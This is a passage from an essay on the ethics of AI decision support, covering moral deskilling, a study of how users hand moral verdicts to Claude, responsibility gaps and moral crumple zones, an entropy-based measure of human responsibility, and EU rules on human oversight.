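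Some moral practice does provide feedback. If the doctor explains her decision clumsily, she sees it in the family's faces, and a colleague may point out something she overlooked. She can learn from this to notice distress or give bad news honestly. But little in her working life will correct a mistaken view about whether age should count. The first premise is therefore more convincing for noticing moral issues and acting well than for reaching verdicts on hard cases. A system that only suggests a verdict may weaken her skills less than one that also picks out the morally relevant facts or writes her message to the family.

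*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives another reason to separate these skills. On Wood and Rebera's account, a virtuous person mostly sees what a situation calls for through trained intuition and experience, and needs to reason from rules only in exceptional cases. If they are right, a junior doctor most needs to meet many patients and take their situations seriously, and arguing with software about ethical theory would be a poor replacement for that.

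### What advice replaces

Whether advice reduces people's practice in deliberating depends on what they would have done without it. The Colorado caseworkers discussed each report before they looked at the score, so they lost little practice by using it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague might otherwise have weighed the reasons alone, given the matter no thought, or asked a friend, whose advice can also replace practice.

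People have taken moral advice from parents and priests for thousands of years, and few people think that this alone destroyed their moral skill. Chatbots differ partly because people can consult them more often than a friend would tolerate. The second premise is therefore more plausible for someone who asks about nearly everything than for someone who asks about one hard decision a year.

Wood and Rebera also give a reason to think that delegation can protect judgement, which they treat as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their main example, a military commander faces several threats at once and expects to run short of judgement if the enemy opens another front. She might let software analyse surveillance data or intercept incoming missiles to save her attention for decisions that need it more. Similarly, a doctor might let software draft the rota to save energy for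 the decision about the bed.

Wood and Rebera's argument is conceptual, and it works best for people who are already skilled. They point out that a veteran commander can decide well with little effort, while novices would use up a lot of judgement because they lack experience. A novice who delegates to save effort may never get that experience. The argument also assumes that people spend the saved effort on harder decisions, but an employer might give them more cases instead.

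### Practice from elsewhere

The third premise has attracted the most replies. Nigel Biggar, whom Poszler and Lange cite in their review, argues that some virtues may decline while others grow. Soldiers who fight through autonomous systems may have less physical courage but more prudence, because they are far from the danger and can think more calmly.

This is a good reply if the question is whether people's characters get worse overall, and if soldiers at a safe distance need less physical courage. It does not help when people still need the virtue they have lost. A doctor who no longer practises weighing one patient's claim against another's may become better at running the ward, but she still needs to be able to weigh those claims to recognise a bad recommendation. To make up for the loss, people have to practise the same skill or a closely related one.

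Eisikovits and Feldman, whom Poszler and Lange also cite, suggest that deskilling at work could spread to private life. That would make the loss more serious, but it would also make the third premise harder to defend. If moral skill carries over from work to home, it presumably also carries over from home to work, so the doctor can keep in practice by raising children and settling quarrels with her brother. If it doesn't carry over, her practice at home won't help her on the ward, but the skill she loses on the ward won't affect her private life. People who fear a general decline in moral skill need to explain why losses would spread more easily than gains.

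Lara replies that the right system gives users more practice. He expects a Socratic assistant's questions to exercise their reasoning until they can make ethical decisions without the assistant. That may happen, but someone who reasons well when a program prompts her to justify her view may not learn to prompt herself. Similarly, a learner driver can do well for months with an instructor who tells her when to check the mirror, and still forget to check it when she drives alone.

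In the past, automation eventually created new areas in which people could develop expertise and wisdom. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor doubts that this will happen by itself again. She argues that present technical, political and economic conditions may disrupt the pattern, partly because machine expertise, or something that looks like it, will be a convenient substitute for human expertise.

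None of the three premises is absurd, but the argument holds only if all of them are true of the same people and the same skill. It is strongest for beginners who consult a system constantly, accept its verdicts without answering questions, and have few other chances to practise. It is much weaker for an experienced doctor who consults a tool twice a month.

### Whether advice can hold back moral progress

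A related argument concerns whole societies. Poszler and Lange use Frank's definition of moral progress as the discovery and application of new values, or greater sensitivity to new sources of harm. According to the argument, such progress needs people who disagree with prevailing norms. Decision support systems follow existing norms and laws, and people who rely on them see fewer alternatives and become less willing to question what they are told. A society that relies on these systems will therefore discover fewer new values.

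The claim about dissent is largely right, but not all progress needs new values. Many opponents of slavery asked their audiences to be consistent with the beliefs about human dignity they already professed. A system that points out contradictions could help with this kind of progress, even if it used only principles its users already held.

How closely a system follows existing norms depends on the kind of system. A triage program with a coded rule will apply that rule until somebody changes it. Schwarz, another author in the review, argues that such systems also favour whatever a developer can quantify, as when the survival tool displays percentages but cannot represent a family's grief. A chatbot can describe unpopular moral views and argue for them if someone asks. But users who don't know of an alternative may not ask, so the chatbot's default answer still matters.

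If millions of people take moral advice from a few chatbots, a company could also shift moral opinion quickly by revising its chatbot's values. The shift might be for the better, but it would have begun with a small group of employees instead of with people who argued for it in public.

In the remaining step of the argument, French and Lindsay predict that the longer people use a system, the less sure of themselves they will become and the less ready to challenge it. Poszler and Lange report no measurements of this. There is some indirect evidence in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which cites two studies in which using AI assistants made people's ideas or writing more uniform. Neither study was about moral views, and a society whose writing is very similar can still have some dissenters.

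Moral progress is also very hard to measure, because researchers would need to know which changes of opinion were improvements. Norms that resist change can block a bad idea as easily as a good one. Researchers could more realistically measure whether people who share an adviser come to hold a narrower range of moral views, and leave open whether that is a loss.

### How little research there is

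*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 937 papers on how digital technology might harm attention, memory, reasoning and other mental abilities. Of the 584 empirical papers, only 21 were about AI tools such as chatbots. The rest were about older technology, including smartphones and the use of several screens at once.

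The AI studies looked mainly at higher-order abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, almost always in adults and university students, and relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. This is a serious weakness because people who have lost some skill at judging may also be worse at noticing the loss. Most studies in the whole collection measured people only once. Žnidarič and colleagues therefore describe the claim that AI erodes higher-order thinking as a hypothesis suggested by early findings.

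The review by Žnidarič and colleagues cannot show whether technology harms thinking on balance, because they deliberately included only work on negative effects and did not assess the quality of individual studies. They report that broader reviews have found the fear of "digital dementia", an earlier alarm about screens and memory, to be vastly overstated. Fears of moral deskilling could also prove overstated, but the review was not designed to examine moral skill.

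Technical AI researchers have paid even less attention to lost skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found no papers on deskilling. In 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and psychologists mostly publish elsewhere, so these results are better evidence of what AI researchers have neglected than of how much is known overall. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, including that such harms are hard to identify early and that companies have little commercial reason to look for them.

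### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues conducted the largest study of how people hand moral decisions to a chatbot in ordinary life. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, while co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud are at the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the results, but outsiders could hardly have obtained the data, and several of the findings are unflattering to Claude.

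Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They call all three distortions "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or does next. A conversation has the potential to distort value judgements when the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot. In a moderate case, the user regularly asks it for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgement to it. A conversation has the potential to distort actions when the user delegates decisions or actions that involve their values, for instance by sending a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

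One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

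About 700 of the 1.5 million conversations would thus be severe cases for value judgements, and about 250 for actions. These averages include many conversations in which no moral question came up, since about 40% of the sample involved software development. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

The ratings are rougher than they appear in the table. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, counting "none". A rater who called every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only when the human chose "severe". A Claude model was also rating other Claude models, and it might rate their moral verdicts as more reasonable than a person would. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

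In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked the chatbot for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. The chatbot most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases that concerned users' actions, it most often wrote a complete script, usually for a personal relationship. Some users said they could not think for themselves.

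This is evidence that people outsource moral deliberation, but a transcript contains only the deliberation that someone typed. A woman who has thought about her marriage for a year before asking "am I wrong?" can look much like one who has not thought about it at all. If she accepts the answer without comment, she may already have agreed with it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as regret. They found such signs for actions in 0.018% of conversations, including some where users had sent messages drafted by Claude and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They found none for value judgements, but this is weak evidence that those were unharmed, because the method could detect harm only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. The experiments in which short chats shifted moral ratings suggest that people often don't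 notice such shifts.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. Positive ratings were less common than average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, so the rise does not establish that people are losing the ability to decide alone. Different people may have started using Claude or rating its answers, and existing users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems.

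These data cannot show a long-term loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations individually and did not track users across them, so they could not see whether anyone changed. They also never observed how users decide without a chatbot, which measuring deskilling would require. Users who seemed dependent or distressed were more likely to have conversations with potential for distortion, but the distress may have come first and led them to seek verdicts.

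Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, judgements and actions, not by the person's abilities, so their study did not set out to measure skill. They point out that losing a skill can be harmless, as when people with satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. Moral skill is harder to give up safely, because someone with poor moral judgement may not be able to tell that her adviser's judgement is poor too, whereas a traveller whose navigation fails will notice that she is in the wrong town.

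### The colonoscopy comparison

The closest measured case of deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after some Polish clinics introduced this software, doctors there found growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it than before.

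Unlike the Claude study, this one measured how people performed without the system, both before and after they had used it. But it was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed at the same time. The doctors may also have kept their skill but become less attentive when nothing on the screen prompted them. If so, a warning might restore their performance faster than retraining would.

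Even if the doctors did lose skill, that would be only indirect evidence about moral skill. Finding growths is a visual task that a specialist repeats many times a week, and a laboratory can confirm what she finds. She gets almost all her practice in the clinic, so software there can affect nearly all of it. Moral decisions are more varied and people make them everywhere, which is a reason to expect moral skill to decline more slowly, or not at all. However, clinics record how many growths their doctors find, and nobody keeps a similar record of moral judgement, so an equally large decline in moral skill could go unnoticed for years.

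### A study that could test the claim

Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, for analyses that follow users across many conversations, and for randomised trials. They cite two randomised trials of sustained interaction with AI, neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being, so trials of this general kind are feasible. To test moral deskilling, a trial would have to last long enough for users' moral skill to change, and then measure that skill with the system switched off.

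Suppose researchers randomly assign junior doctors to four groups for two years. In ethically difficult cases, the first group uses a system that recommends what to do, the second uses one that only asks questions, the third talks to a senior colleague, and the fourth gets no special help. The third group is needed because the problem may come from relying on advice in general, rather than on machines in particular.

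All the doctors would work through new written cases alone at the start of the trial, after each year, and six months after it ends. Researchers could score whether the doctors notice a moral issue that nobody has pointed out, how many relevant considerations they raise, and whether they catch a bad argument for a conclusion they like. They could not score the verdicts, since there is no agreed answer about who should get the bed. Scorers should not know which group a doctor was in. The doctors would also keep a brief diary of the moral decisions they make at work and at home, to test whether advice reduces practice and whether other practice makes up for it.

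Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need about 390 doctors in each group at the end. If a quarter dropped out, they would have to start with about 2,100 in total. Many doctors in the other groups would consult chatbots anyway, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the effect, so the researchers would also need to record what everyone actually used.

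If Vallor's argument is right, doctors who received recommendations would do worse alone than doctors who received no help, and their diaries would show less practice. If they did worse despite practising just as much, the cause would have to be something else, such as reduced attention. If Lara's reply is right, the group with the questioning system would do best and would keep its advantage six months after the system was removed. The same answers could also show whether doctors who had used the same system gave a narrower range of verdicts than the rest.

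## Who is responsible for a decision made on advice

A doctor who keeps her skills can still act on a bad estimate. Suppose the survival tool gives the man a 70% chance and the woman 55%, so the doctor admits the man, and the woman dies. An investigation later finds that his figure should have been 50%, lower than hers. When the woman's family ask who is responsible, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame someone else.

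### What the family might be asking

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) lists four meanings of "responsibility". Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job, such as the doctor's duty to allocate the bed. Causal responsibility is what a person contributed to an outcome. Legal responsibility, or liability, determines whom a court can punish or order to pay. Moral responsibility makes praise or blame appropriate. Accountability is a separate concept, the duty to explain and answer for a decision to others who can impose consequences.

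Someone can have one kind of responsibility without another. The hospital might have to compensate the family even if nobody deserves blame, because the law sometimes imposes strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The doctor might have to explain her decision to an inquiry that then clears her of blame.

The usual conditions of moral responsibility are control over the outcome and knowledge of the relevant facts. In a thesis on autonomous systems, Porter lists two more: the person must be capable of moral agency and must have helped cause the outcome.

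The doctor meets most of these conditions, since she caused the outcome and could have admitted the woman instead. She may not meet the knowledge condition, because she did not know the 70% was wrong. Ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have found out. If the man's record contained an alarming test result that the tool did not take into account, she should have noticed it.

### The responsibility gap

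A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which nobody meets the conditions of moral responsibility. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with ordinary objects. If a candle burns normally and sets a house on fire, its user is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For a machine, the manual provides this knowledge. By specifying what the machine will do, the manufacturer hands control of it to the operator.

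Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine lacks this control, because the machine's behaviour depends on what it learns in use.
3. The operator often lacks it too, because the machine works too fast to supervise or has information that the operator does not.
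4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift improves by trial and error.

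Matthias gives the fourth step little attention. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies his argument to AI agents and supports this step on the legal grounds that software lacks legal personhood, intent or the necessary capacity. These grounds do not settle the moral question, though most philosophical accounts also deny that today's software is a moral agent.

The argument does not transfer directly to decision support, because most of the machines Matthias discusses act without a person approving each action. In a note about a program that looks for lung cancer cells, he says the "trivial solution" is to have an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility. He rejects this only because the program is meant for places that have no expert, whereas an intensive-care unit has one.

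But an expert solves the problem only if she can check the output. The doctor was free to admit the woman, but she had no way to recalculate the 70%. Any responsibility gap in cases like hers comes mainly from a lack of knowledge, while in the lift's case it also comes from a lack of control. The gap can arise even if the machine doesn't keep learning, because a tool whose settings never change after installation can be just as hard for her to check.

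The second step is the easiest to attack. A developer who cannot predict which estimates will be wrong can still measure how many are. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help to assign responsibility. However, people are often responsible for risks they take without knowing who will be harmed. A haulage firm that knows 3% of its lorries have faulty brakes would not be excused because it could not predict which one would crash. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings.

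This shrinks the gap considerably, leaving only harm from tools that developers tested properly and described honestly, and that users consulted with care. Some harm of that kind has always existed. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. He worries that such cases will become common. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem, which seems right when everyone has been careful. But careless people may also claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

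### The user, the institution and everyone else

One reply to Matthias is that the user chose to defer. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian, but people blame him for deciding to drink and drive. A doctor who habitually accepts percentages without asking how often they are wrong may likewise be responsible for the habit, even if she could not have spotted a particular error.

This reply holds only if she had a real choice earlier. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators, who lacked training, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They had not chosen to work that way. If a hospital orders its doctors to follow a tool,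 or gives them two minutes per patient, the hospital has made much of the choice to defer.

The institution may therefore bear some responsibility. It bought the tool, set the staffing levels and decided how much training to provide. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, distinguish the client who commissions an algorithm, the analysts who design it and the decision-makers who use it, although the client and the decision-maker can be the same person.

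Bellenguez and colleagues use a delivery round as their running example. Someone who plans a route by hand seldom finds the shortest one, so drivers have some slack. An algorithm that minimises distance can remove that slack and exhaust them. The client may have asked for the shortest route, or the analysts may have minimised distance because analysts usually do. Analysts have to set general rules in advance, while decision-makers learn about the exceptions through experience. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that each group may assume a problem is the other's responsibility.

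That could easily have happened with the survival tool. The developer may have assumed that doctors would know what "survival" meant, and the doctors may have assumed that the developer had chosen the right measure. If so, nobody examined the question, but this would not be a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because either side could have asked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, complex systems make it harder to say afterwards who was responsible. That difficulty is a serious practical problem, but it does not mean that nobody was responsible.

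A more ambitious reply is that too many people are responsible, which Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, calls "responsibility abundance". He quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully, though not solely, responsible for the death.

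Kiener applies this to a kind of responsibility he calls strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would be callous to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement of his part in it and an account of the care he took.

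On this view, the doctor, the developers and the managers who bought the tool all owe the woman's family an answer. Even someone who contributed very little has this obligation, though it may be weaker. The doctor also cannot avoid it by saying that any colleague would have followed the tool. Kiener holds that the person who brought about the outcome remains answerable for it, and that a backup cause that never operates bears no responsibility.

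Matthias gives responsibility two meanings: being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, and being a fitting target of reactions such as resentment or gratitude. Kiener's argument closes the gap for the first meaning but leaves it open for the second, since a careful doctor, developer and manager could each truthfully tell the family that they did their best. The family would then have an explanation from each of them but no one to resent. If all three were careful, that may be the correct result, but many people want more than explanations when they ask who is responsible.

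Abundance also has a practical cost, as Kiener recognises. When twenty people owe an answer, each can refer the family to the next.

### The moral buffer

People can also stop feeling responsible for decisions they are still responsible for. Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for something that lets people distance themselves morally from their actions, such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation. A buffer can make it less clear who acted, and this can make it easier for people to switch off self-criticism in order to do something reprehensible, which the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement.

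Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. She fears that overworked staff who have seen it make many accurate predictions will come to treat its output as a rule, and will feel that the computer decided to end life support.

The supporting evidence is indirect. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to someone who was secretly an actor. Cummings reports that 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was somewhere else and out of contact. This is relevant to an operator who launches missiles from a thousand miles away, but less so to a doctor who has met both patients. The orders also came from a person, not from software. In another study she cites, 29 male computer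 science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The group was small, and the students were giving opinions about computers, not making decisions with them.

Cummings also criticises a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks the dog could make planning an attack feel less serious, which is plausible, but she offers no test of it.

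Some emotional distance is useful, as Cummings accepts for police officers, soldiers and medical staff. A doctor overwhelmed by pity for one family may treat another unfairly. She can be calm about a decision and still regard it as her own, but distance is troubling when it makes her feel that she did not decide at all.

Accountability might counteract this. Cummings describes a simulated flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their performance missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong directives. The professional pilots in the study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers showed no such benefit.

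### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. According to Douer and Meyer, this can happen because designers often keep a human in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to do so. When something goes wrong, that person still has the role and the moral and legal responsibility that comes with it.

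The Patriot operators were in a position like this, since they formally had a veto but little chance to use it well. A doctor would be in a similar position if her hospital required her to follow the survival tool and then named only her in its report on the woman's death.

Blaming the person who used a system is sometimes fair. Leib and colleagues mention that courts have fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. In one case, an attorney submitted documents containing false information. Lawyers normally have the time and training to check what they file, so the blame in such cases falls on people who had control.

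A buffer makes people feel less responsible than they are, while a crumple zone leads others to blame them for more than they controlled. Both could happen to one doctor, who feels at the time that the computer has decided and later learns that the inquiry holds only her responsible. Operators may also blame themselves too much. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that they take a disproportionate share of the blame for a team's failures while sharing the credit for its successes.

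### Measuring a person's contribution

Whether someone is in a crumple zone depends on how much they really contributed. Douer and Meyer propose a measure of this based on entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. In general, the entropy of a variable *X* is:

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

They define human causal responsibility for an action *Z* as:

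Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the data that the automated part of the system acquires, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the final action. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once everything on the automated side is known. The model assumes that all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human.

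If the system only gives one of two classifications, *Y*, and the person then chooses the action, *X*, the formula becomes:

Resp(*X*) = H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*)

Suppose a tool advises "admit" for half of all patients and "refuse" for the other half, and a doctor follows each kind of advice 95% of the time. She then admits half the patients, so H(*X*) is 1 bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is:

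−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.29 bits

Her score is therefore 0.29 / 1, or about 0.29. The table gives the scores for other rates, again with evenly split advice.

| How often she follows the advice | Her causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer use the measure to criticise policies that merely require a human in the loop. Their main example is a weapon system whose operator can override every classification. If the system is much better than the operator at telling targets from non-targets, a rational operator will nearly always follow it and will score close to zero. The operator makes the final decision but hardly affects which targets the system attacks. This warning is useful because it applies even when the operator is neither lazy nor biased.

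However, the measure does not capture moral responsibility. A doctor who studies every record, weighs the reasons, and would override the tool if she found a mistake may still agree with it every time because the tool is good. She would then score 0, the same as a colleague who clicks "accept" without reading. A doctor who always does the opposite of the advice also scores 0, because her actions are just as predictable from it. A doctor who ignores both the patients and the tool and tosses a coin scores 1.

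The score depends on whether the system's output predicts the person's action, not on why the person acted. Douer and Meyer present it as a measure of a person's unique causal contribution, so by their definition a careful doctor can correctly score zero. It would still be a mistake to excuse her or her colleague because of that score, since a person can be fully responsible for an outcome that would have happened anyway. In Kiener's example, each of two assassins is fully responsible for a death, even though the other's shot would have been enough to cause it.

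The measure can also overstate the influence of advice. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decisions score 0.83 in cases where the judge saw the recommendation and 0.91 in cases where the judge did not. The decisions and recommendations concerned the same defendants, so they often agreed without any influence. Only the difference of about 0.08 between the two scores can plausibly reflect the advice, rather than the full 0.17 between 0.83 and 1. Studies that use the measure to assess influence therefore need a comparison group that decides without the system's output.

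The score is also an average over many decisions and assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time, so it doesn't suit an inquiry into one death. Douer and Meyer describe an alternative that gives each person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make that person's choice decisive. If a triage committee of three votes 2–1 to admit the man, each member of the majority was decisive and scores 1. If the vote is 3–0, one other member would have to switch to make any member's vote decisive, so each scores 1/2. The scores add up to more than 1 in both cases, which fits Zimmerman's rejection of the pie. But the method requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and with people and software, often only a probability is available.

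In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested their own measure of responsibility in two laboratory experiments, where participants sorted items into two categories with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how much they felt they had contributed. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a very good system, who relied on it less than they should have and took on more responsibility than was optimal. The experiments are good evidence that people notice how much they contribute to a simple classification task, but they don't show whether people would feel answerable for someone's death.

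### Feeling responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked about moral responsibility directly. In their simulation, 274 people oversaw a delivery drone that flew by itself until it met a problem such as bad weather. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth the drone crashed whatever people chose.

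Drone overseers who had only one action to choose felt less morally responsible for a crash than those who had two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had known less. The number of options made no significant difference as long as there were at least two. Having one option improved accuracy, but reducing six options to four or two did not. Designers therefore face a trade-off between the drone's safety and its overseers' sense of responsibility.

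The people given one action could formally still reject it, but across all the groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call the option to reject everything a "pseudo-choice" because it could not solve the drone's problem.

Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet people who had several options felt more responsible for it than people who had one. Their feelings seem to have depended on the number of options on the screen, not their actual control over the outcome. A designer could exploit this by offering a doctor two useless alternatives to the recommended option. She would feel and look responsible, which would make it easy to blame her for the system's failure.

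The participants were not drone experts, and no real drone crashed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract reports that the groups did not differ in how responsible they thought the AI was, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence that people with restricted choices blame the AI than that they feel less responsible themselves.

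### Punishing people who followed advice

A person who followed advice also has to face other people's judgement. In a 2025 experiment, Leib and colleagues had 60 people choose whether to keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice from a person or from GPT-4 that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Another 633 people then learned what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and what they had chosen. These evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took 3 from the decision-maker.

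| What a selfish decision-maker had read | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Advice to be selfish | 4.34 |
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Advice to be generous | 6.12 |

Following bad advice partly excused a selfish person, saving them about 3 points on average, or 13 pence. It made almost no difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI. After selfish advice, the average was 4.35 with a human adviser and 4.33 with an AI.

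When someone followed selfish advice, evaluators did assign slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser. On a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's), the averages were 37.8 and 35.7. Leib and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and a difference of two points may be too small to affect what people will pay to punish. The scale also made evaluators divide a fixed total of responsibility, so anyone who agreed with Zimmerman that the decision-maker and the adviser were both fully responsible could not say so.

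Evaluators never read the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether a persuasive argument is a better excuse than a bare recommendation. The harm was also small and affected a charity. People might be much less forgiving of a doctor who said she had only followed the software.

Evaluators were slightly harsher on people who had ignored advice, even when those people had done the right thing. Generous decision-makers lost little overall, but evaluators spent 2.24 points punishing those who had rejected selfish advice from a person, compared with 1.92 points for those who had received no advice. If professionals expect a similar reaction, they have a reason to follow a recommendation they believe is wrong. Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail decisions depends on this kind of incentive.

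## Rules and designs for keeping human judgement independent

The right to reject advice may not keep a professional's judgement independent, partly because professionals fear blame. Even so, one of lawmakers' main safeguards is human oversight, which means that a person can check, override or stop a system. Designers have instead tried changing what the person sees and when.

### Two European rules

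The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in employment, policing, courts and medicine. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that a system's provider must enable the people overseeing it to be aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output. They describe responsibility as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. Deployers' duties include providing competent human oversight (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

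Knowing that a system can make mistakes gives people little protection on its own. Skitka told the students in her study that their automated aid could be wrong, but they still followed most of its wrong directives.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product safety law, such as AI embedded in medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The amendments also softened a duty on staff training, so providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

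If the survival tool is part of a medical device, the duties apply from August 2028. A tool already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old tool for years without the new safeguards.

The second rule already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" seems to leave decision support entirely outside the article, since a person makes the final decision.

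The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would lack protection, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to justify a decision it had not made.

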